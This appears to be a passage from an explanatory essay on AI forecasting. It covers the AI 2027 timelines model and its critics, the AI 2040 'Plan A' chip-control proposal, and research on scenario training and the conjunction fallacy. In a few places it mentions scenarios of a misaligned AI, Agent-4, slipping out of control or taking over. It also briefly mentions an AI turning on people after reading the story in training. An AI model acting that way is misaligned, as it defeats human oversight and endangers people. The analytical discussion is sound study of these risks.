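In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models extends a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then checks which tasks AIs can complete. An AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80 percent of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

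They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was six weeks. METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months over the long run but about every 3.5 months recently, and the two forecasters settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

The last choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and another 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10 percent to growth that slows down.

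The shape of the curve makes a large difference. If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they take six years. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, they take three years. On the second curve, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

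Finally, the model shortens the estimated time because AIs would increasingly help with the research, and makes small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased AI models. A computer repeats the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs from ranges of values, which produces a spread of dates.

The second model starts from the date when AIs would reach top marks on a set of research engineering tasks, then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. For example, AIs would still have to learn to work without ready-made tests and detailed instructions. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for this, Lifland 6, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch 18. FutureSearch's account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, roughly agrees with the forecast date for top marks but disputes the time added to close the gaps.

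| Median year for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | none given |
| Model adding up the gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final forecast, allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

When the forecasters accounted for factors the models left out, such as geopolitics and the economy, all of their predicted dates moved later. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 arrives about three years before Lifland's final median forecast.

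### What titotal found

In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) and paid titotal 500 dollars for finding mistakes.

The most serious mistake concerned how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland estimated that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He had meant the extra speed to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would put the multiplier at 1.87 by the halfway point. The code instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier and got 3.06. titotal had noticed that something was wrong by running the model backwards, which implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier.

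Correcting this one error moved the median nine months later. Together with the other corrections suggested by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median on the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30. The authors call this normal for a young field, and a 30 percent chance of something so important would still deserve attention. But the corrections roughly doubled the expected wait, so the original model can't have been much of a reason to choose 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a replacement that puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did.

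The two sides still disagree about the superexponential curve. titotal pointed out that it reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work today would get there just as soon. The AI 2027 team replied that if AIs were that weak, their horizons would also be doubling more slowly, so the whole curve should move later.

AI 2027 gives two reasons for expecting the length of tasks that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially. First, an AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have no limit to its horizon, and exponential growth can't reach that point in a finite time. Second, long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new learning than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

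Lifland has since raised the chance of superexponential growth to about 90 percent. His arguments give some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but the forecast depended on it bending almost immediately. Based on his own coding experience, he expects the effect to become substantial only when tasks take weeks or months, and he concedes the curve he used is too aggressive at short horizons. titotal also showed that very different curves fit the existing data, and the authors agreed. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance but thought the critique sometimes demanded too close a match with the past.

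A graph in the story caused more embarrassment. It appeared in a box headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027" and showed time horizons rising steeply towards that date. The team had drawn a simplified curve instead of using the model's output. Each doubling on it was supposed to be 15 percent easier than the last, whereas the model used 10 percent. The team later found that a coding mistake had also given the curve the wrong shape. By then Kokotajlo and Alexander had told readers online that the results of newly released AIs were consistent with their prediction.

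The authors apologised. Lifland had intended to use a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication. They added that the mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than the model's own, so the new results would have looked more impressive against the real forecast. That may be true, but anyone who checked new results against the curve wrongly thought they were testing the model.

titotal's broader complaint was that a gripping story with charts and code behind it had made guesswork look like rigorous research. The authors answered that nobody can forecast AI with the certainty of physics, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. People have to guess anyway, since someone deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on how soon AI will transform the job. This is a good argument for having a model. In December 2025 the authors also added a note to the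 forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful in April.

### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the team began writing, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures they imagined.

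The modal year is the most likely one, while the median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. A forecaster might give a 10 percent chance to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 12 percent to 2028 and 8 percent to 2029, and spread the other half thinly over later years. The modal year would then be 2027 and the median 2029. This forecaster could correctly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there was a 70 percent chance that the event would not have happened by the end of that year.

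The median forecast date for a new technology is usually later than the mode, because the technology can arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. MIRI says that firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation, for example, might delay it. A hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but not by as much. MIRI accepted that a loss of control at the end of 2027 was the most likely single story, but still put the median at around 2030 or 2031.

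A title can't explain any of this, and people who see a year in one will naturally take it for the year the authors expect. The website made the mistake easier by describing the story as a "best guess", which in ordinary speech means the date someone expects. A box about uncertainty also describes the AIs' progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". This refers to how long the progress takes once it begins, but readers could easily take it to mean the year. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the site explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

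### The charge of inevitability

Some criticism of AI 2027 did not depend on whether its numbers were right. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a published conversation between Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, Huang complained that the story's events move forward like a train, so the future seems to happen to people who actually help shape it. Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, found nothing in the story about what she should do. A friend in AI safety told her it was depressing. Dai compared the authors to a climate scientist who writes a novel about global warming and does nothing more.

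They also thought the story spent too little time on decisions that real people would find difficult. In it, employers adopt AI as soon as it is good enough, and safety researchers who are terrified of misaligned AI let AIs take over their work without enough checks.

The plot contains many decisions. The president puts off nationalising OpenBrain, the company keeps Agent-2 to itself, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats about an arms control treaty "lead nowhere". AI 2027 has a paragraph on how such a treaty might be monitored and enforced, and explains that American officials prefer to extend their lead, but it never shows what would have followed if the two governments had agreed to one at that point. It shows an alternative outcome only for the committee's decision, and Huang found it bleak that the fate of humanity should depend on whether a vote goes six to four or four to six.

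Huang also objected to how the authors used their credentials. The site mentions Lifland's first place in a RAND forecasting ranking and Kokotajlo's earlier successes, which may persuade newcomers that the predictions are reliable. Yet the authors also say that they aren't particularly attached to this scenario. Huang called these mixed signals, because a precise line on a chart anchors people's expectations even when they are told that the margins of error are wide.

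The authors published their code, paid their critics and lowered their probabilities, which people relying only on their reputations would be unlikely to do. But they say the timelines model didn't go viral as the story did, so the corrections have probably reached far fewer people than the original date.

Jasmine Sun's introduction to *forecasts vs. fiction* summarises a broader criticism by the computer scientist Ben Recht, who argues that forecasts and expert surveys confuse measurement with advocacy because their framing always serves the goals of whoever designed them. The timelines model partly supports his argument, since its charts look like measurements but many of the inputs are the judgements of people who already took the idea of AI arriving soon very seriously. But an author's motives don't determine whether a forecast is right. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same gap-by-gap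 method and got 2032, and the authors printed that result next to their own.

Scholars of science and technology use the word "imaginaries" for shared pictures of the future that influence which technologies people fund and build. Huang gives the example of venture capital, where investors fund whatever they expect to succeed and the funding helps it succeed. Similarly, officials and executives who come to regard a race with China as a fact may act in ways that cause one.

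Kokotajlo has replied to most of this. According to Dai and Huang, he told Huang that the team didn't expect to influence events much, and that its recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also said there were no adults in the room, so a broad public conversation was better than having a few powerful people pull strings. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence. It is also hard to see how he could start a broad public conversation without influencing events. Huang wondered, too, why the team hadn't waited and published everything together. The recommendations came out in 2026 as *AI 2040*.

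Kokotajlo admits that the chance of AI 2027 coming true exactly as written is extremely small. To counter false certainty, he wants more people to write scenarios, so that readers see a branching tree of possible futures. The team ran a contest to encourage this, but it attracted only about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor.

He discusses two ways *AI 2027* could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The first is that an AI might turn on people because it had read the story in training. In that case, he says, its makers should remove the story but still not trust the AI, just as astronauts who find raccoons in their rocket should take them out but still stay on the ground. He worries more that AI companies will use the story to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that a rival might get there first.

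He answers that the companies would find some other excuse, and that keeping quiet would be like not telling anyone that a bus is heading for a cliff in case the driver speeds up. He hopes the companies will slow down, though in the more likely ending of his own story, the committee hears the warning about Agent-4 and carries on.

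## What writing a scenario can reveal to its authors

Kokotajlo hopes that readers learn from *AI 2027*, but he also recommends writing scenarios to improve one's own picture of the future. In an abstract argument, a writer can go from premise to conclusion without saying who does what in between. Someone might argue, for instance, that AI companies dislike regulation and so will resist it. A writer who works through this month by month has to decide which company is ahead, what its rivals know and what each would do next, and may find that only one of the companies would resist.

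While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realized that AI companies that fall behind could gain a selfish reason to call for regulation and transparency, regardless of their earlier positions, as he recalled in *forecasts vs. fiction*. In the scenario, one company starts using AI to speed up its own research while its rivals are a couple of months behind. Rules that slow everyone down would then hurt the leader most.

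His favourite example came from one of the war games for *AI 2027*. Players suggested having the superhuman AIs design a reliable lie detector, which would give treaty negotiators the assurance they always want that the other side will keep its word. Every day, both countries would use it to question their leaders about whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone was breaking the treaty or planning to. A government could then cheat only if its own chain of command didn't notice, so agreements that had looked hopeless became possible. But the president in the game also used the machine to test officials' loyalty. Many failed, and the crisis that followed involved a coup and a countercoup.

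The players learned how one invention, the lie detector, might affect both diplomacy and a president's hold on power. The game doesn't show that such a machine could exist, and Kokotajlo only guesses that it could. Herman Kahn had recommended using scenarios to combine matters that specialists treat separately, as the game did here. A list of future inventions might have included the lie detector but probably not the coup. Still, the evidence is anecdotal. Kokotajlo remembers the ideas that came to him this way, but he can't know which he would have had anyway.

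### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project has turned this experience into a test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal writes a plausible history in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is pursuing their own interests, given what the others are doing. If the history works only because a rival government overlooks an obvious move or something else unlikely happens, the writer has found a weak point in the proposal.

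Some proposals fail almost immediately when written into a scenario. A call for democratic, multinational development of AI may turn out to contain no plan. The goal "Beat China" doesn't specify what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new jobs, but retraining would help workers displaced by AI only until AI learned those new jobs too.

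Suppose, for example, that in 2026 Congress makes the leading AI developers strictly liable, so that they must pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. In theory, this should make them more cautious. The AI Futures Project tests this idea by adding the law to the scenario in *AI 2027*.

At first the law may persuade a company to hold back a risky product. By late 2027, though, OpenBrain must either continue with Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or stop and give up its lead over DeepCent. The law would bring about a happy ending only if OpenBrain's managers feared a lawsuit more than losing that lead or losing control of Agent-4, which could lead to human extinction. They have little reason to fear one, because Agent-4 has not yet hurt any customers, and if it takes over, no court will be left to hear the case.

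Supporters of liability have two answers, and the AI Futures Project accepts both. They may think the main danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts would survive and companies would have to pay. Or they may see liability as one useful part of a larger package. They should then describe a future in which the law matters and ask how far they had to distort events to make it matter.

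If an insurer had refused to cover OpenBrain in 2026 unless the company could show how it checked its models' honesty, Agent-4 might have turned out differently in AI 2027. Whether a policy seems to help in a scenario depends on how hard the writer looks for ways it could, and a sceptic may not look very hard.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a building firm for blueprints and cost estimates, which don't guarantee the firm a contract but do help the client reject unrealistic bids.

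The group changed its own advice at least once after scrutinising a scenario. While drafting *AI 2040*, the writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that neither country could reliably check that the other had paused, because much of the technology needed did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also became one of their real policy priorities.

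However, people can find this gap without writing a story. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, analysed the same problem directly and concluded that governments could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had checked.

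### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, after spending most of the previous year on it. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes good decisions "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its own interests, even if that means trying to cheat. China accepts the deal because it too fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

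The agreement works by controlling chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that these measures would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

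Companies also have to publish their AI research, which lets others catch up and outsiders spot dangerous practices. In the early 2030s the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on what AI can do. They stop mid-decade, at about the level of the best human experts, and put AIs at that level to work on alignment.

The AI Futures Project treats the part of the story where governments carry out the plan as a recommendation, and what happens as a result as a prediction. The plan assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that no company will slow down much on its own.

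Because the story has dates, the writers had to decide how long the delay could last. Alexander lists several limits. Arms control agreements break down, as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did before it expired in 2026. A government might use the missing 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project, which the team calculates would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people could eventually train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Plan A has to finish before these deadlines, which someone who simply calls for a pause until AI is safe can ignore.

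Working out the details also exposed a danger in the plan. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve, points out that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve much faster than if the two governments had never made the deal.

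Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed targets might tempt a government to strike first, or to strike after a false alarm. Kahn saw a similar danger in vulnerable missiles.

### Could the deal happen?

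Some readers reject Plan A because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Friedman's objection is more damaging because it would apply even if the authors were right about the technology.

Friedman argues that two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A attracts China with access to American research and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Inspectors can catch a country cheating, but they can't give it a reason to stay in the deal when a new president arrives or the balance of power shifts. In his view, a scenario that tests a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends".

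A second critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, found a gap in one of the story's scenes. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones want a ban. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic asks why either country would let its rival cripple its economy without first agreeing on a procedure for settling disputes. The scene was detailed enough for a reader to notice this problem, which a summary promising "joint regulation" would have hidden. The authors didn't notice it themselves; they had debated how much structure to include and were content with what they had.

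Kokotajlo replied that anyone with a better procedure was welcome to propose it, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race. The critic had also doubted that China would see itself as falling behind. Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, his argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker, but the United States would then have more reason to want one.

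He gave a fuller defence in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He expects the checking equipment to cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, and to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. He also compares the deal to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries had been near enemies, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout, yet their staffs planned the war together.

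His answer is stronger on the technology than on the politics. The Oxford report also says verification is achievable, although Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists important parts of the work as not started or behind schedule. The wartime comparison shows that rivals can cooperate without trust. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States before the alliance took shape, while under Plan A the two governments would have to act before AI has done anything comparable.

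The authors don't claim that the deal is likely. According to Friedman, they individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance at launch. By late July their range was 5 to 20 percent. Friedman also reports that they estimated a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo adds that even if governments adopted Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent, but he thinks every alternative is worse. With these estimates the authors can answer the charge of naivety, but not Friedman's complaint that the story takes American politics for granted. In the story, a series of alarming episodes convinces the government that AI is slipping out of its control, and the president proposes the deal to China. Friedman objects that even an alarmed president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the companies that own the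 data centres.

Writers can also miss an option. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that the American government might take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from Plan A and its alternatives.

### One best guess or ten futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried not to rely on one story. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced these to nine yes-or-no questions. Two of the questions were whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, would sign a binding safety agreement.

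Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers threw out those that contradicted themselves. For example, an American company can't be a year ahead of all its competitors if the American lead over China is less than a year. They also dropped combinations that seemed implausible or of little use to policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* groups the rest into five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates.

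Feedback from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, changed some of the endings. The researchers had assumed that an arms race between states would lead to open conflict, but commenters thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final set of scenarios includes both. Someone writing a single best guess would have had to choose one, and anyone planning around that story might have prepared only for that outcome.

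The researchers also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The set therefore makes open models look more dangerous than the researchers' own beliefs justify. They also decided not to assign probabilities. A minister can check whether a policy works in all ten futures, but if it fails in two, the set doesn't show how much that matters.

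The AI Futures Project accepts that authors can become too attached to one scenario, and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. In workshops Kokotajlo has run, each participant spends three hours writing a personal forecast, and the group then tapes the forecasts to a wall in order of how quickly AI advances. Two participants can then find the date when their forecasts diverge, which gives them something specific to argue about and later check.

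### A test of scenario training

Scenario training did reasonably well in at least one large experiment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on a contest sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. In its first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

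The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they subtracted 1 from the forecast probability if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, then squared the results and added them up. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

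| Average Brier score, first year (lower is better) | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Working alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

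Overall, people with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. A simple average across all three ways of working and all three periods gives scores of 0.36 for no training, 0.34 for scenario training and 0.31 for probability training (lower is better). The difference between the two courses was less certain than the difference between scenario training and none. If the courses were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year, so the evidence for it comes from one season.

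The scenario course was also quite unlike writing *AI 2027*. It taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees, avoid predicting too much change, and not give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. This is closer to the Centre for Future Generations' method than to writing one long story. Because some of the lessons were about probability, the experiment can't show how much the imagining helped. The questions also stayed open for an average of only 102 days, whereas *AI 2040* covers more than a decade.

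The more successful course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before. Plan A can do this for part of its story, by counting how many arms control agreements lasted ten years, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count.

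## Why added detail makes a story seem likelier

With no past cases to count, many readers judge a scenario by how coherent the story is, and detail usually makes it more coherent. A launch order is easier to believe once the reader knows about the broken radar and the frightened adviser. But each added condition also makes the story less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen.

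This follows from the conjunction rule, the law that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In symbols:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B once A has happened. P(B given A) can't be greater than 1, so the product can't be greater than P(A). This holds even if A is the usual cause of B.

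### Ten steps and twenty routes

Suppose a writer describes an accidental nuclear war in ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. A reader would think each next step likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Out of 1,000 histories that begin the same way, about 800 get past the first step, 640 past the second and 107 past the tenth. If the writer adds an eleventh step with the same 80 percent chance, perhaps to explain why nobody called Moscow, the chance of the whole story falls to about 9 percent, even though the story may now be more convincing.

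That is the chance of this one story, and a nuclear war could start in other ways. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to one, each with a 1 percent chance of happening this century. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. A story about any one of these routes can therefore illustrate the danger of nuclear war even though that particular story will almost certainly never happen.

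The 18 percent depends on the routes being independent. If all twenty began with the same crisis and always happened together, the total would be 1 percent. If no two could ever happen together, it would be 20 percent. Readers of a single scenario don't learn how many other routes there are or how much they overlap.

Kokotajlo can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that *AI 2027* is extremely unlikely to come true exactly as written and that something like it is a serious danger. Similarly, a critic who showed that North Korea would never attack Washington would refute Jacobsen's story but would not show that nuclear war is unlikely.

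Some details don't make a story any less likely. The flight time that Jacobsen gives for a Russian missile is a fact about missiles, and it would be true even if no war ever happened. The destruction of the Diablo Canyon power plant does make the story less likely, but the plot would work almost as well with another target, so it makes more sense to estimate the likelihood of a second strike than of a strike on that particular plant. Authors seldom say which details they would swap for others.

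### The forecasters in Istanbul

People often break the conjunction rule, even when forecasting is their job. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations, also in 1983.

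The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break in relations and 0.47 percent for the break together with the invasion. Both events happening cannot be more likely than a break in relations with or without an invasion, yet the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely.

A few months earlier, the two psychologists had asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia similar questions. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly.

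| Event in 1983 | Average estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| 30 percent fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.

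Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen. In another of their problems, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Students who mistakenly gave a higher figure for the second group put it at 45 percent on average. Other students, who estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59 percent. Since the mistaken answers were lower, the first students had apparently not just confused their second question with this one.

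Adding a cause seems to increase a story's apparent likelihood most when the reader would not have thought of that cause. Students read about Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. In one group, 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, the list said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50 percent ranked this above drug addiction. The version with the motive is less probable, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason. The psychologists saw this effect in similar problems when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and didn't come to mind immediately. They suspect that the oil question had a smaller effect than the Polish one because anyone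 reading about a collapse in oil consumption already thinks of prices.

Jacobsen doesn't explain why North Korea attacks. Reviewers would probably have found her opening easier to accept if she had supplied a good motive, even though an attack for one particular reason can't be more probable than an attack for any reason.

### Did people misread the questions?

The best-known conjunction problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Eighty-five percent of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

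Critics mainly object that answers like these are not mistakes. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. On one long-standing view, probabilities describe how often something happens over many cases, so the laws of probability don't apply to a single woman's job. Another objection is that "bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", can sound like "bank teller who isn't a feminist", and someone who reads it that way hasn't broken any law of probability.

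Tversky and Kahneman had already tested the objection about language. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked doctors to rank the likelihood of symptoms for several patients, including one with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 percent rated an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of 62 doctors asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms. In a dice game played without any mention of probability, 65 percent of students playing for real money bet on a sequence that was less likely to win than another on offer.

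These results make it hard to blame misreading for most of the errors, but wording matters a great deal. In the heart attack problem, 65 percent of students made the error when they estimated percentages. The rate was 25 percent when students instead estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11 percent when they also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the high rates do not show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

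The philosophical objection that probability doesn't apply to single events is hard to use in an argument about catastrophes, because anyone who accepts it has to stop calling a nuclear war likely or unlikely. Neither Jacobsen nor her critics have wanted to do that. Counting is more useful, because readers can try it on a scenario by imagining 1,000 histories and asking how many get past each step. Counting may work less well for a book-length scenario with dozens of conditions than for the heart attack problem, which had only two.

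### Imagining one outcome and listing many

A story can also raise an estimate when readers don't commit the conjunction fallacy. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted.

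Carroll also had some students explain the imagined result, which made no further difference. He concluded that an event seems likelier once it is easier to imagine. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the events were hypothetical, so Jacobsen's use of the word "scenario" throughout her book may not keep the events from seeming likelier to her readers. But the football result was mixed, and the students imagined the events themselves, which may have a different effect from reading someone else's account.

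Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. In Koehler's account, they temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently and neglect the alternatives.

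Kokotajlo writes his scenarios year by year, treating each year as having happened before he writes the next. Koehler's review suggests that this could make him too confident in the future he is describing. Any such effect did not stop his median for *AI 2027* from moving later by a year while the team was writing. Nobody knows where it would have moved if he had spent those months on a story in which AI progress stalls.

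Writing several scenarios instead of one can still make a catastrophe seem likelier. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) showed that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description lists particular ways it could happen, and a lower one when particular alternatives to it are listed. For example, "nuclear war this century" and "nuclear war this century through a false alarm, a clash at sea, a coup or anything else" cover the same futures and should get the same probability, but people would probably give the second a higher one. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues) examined the same tendency in doctors, who can give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has listed.

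Unlike the Polish invasion, this kind of detail does not narrow the event, so a higher estimate may be an improvement. Someone asked about nuclear war in general may think only of a deliberate attack and forget about false alarms. But the list may make people count the same danger twice or give a minor possibility too much weight. If most branches in the tree of scenarios Kokotajlo hopes for end in catastrophe because those are the ones people write, readers may think catastrophe likelier than the writers do.

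### What happened to Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested branching scenarios on experts. He collected forecasts from political specialists for almost 20 years, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he found that the more accurate ones tended to be "foxes", who combine many ideas and readily change their minds. The less accurate "hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything. Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, so one might expect the exercises to help hedgehogs most.

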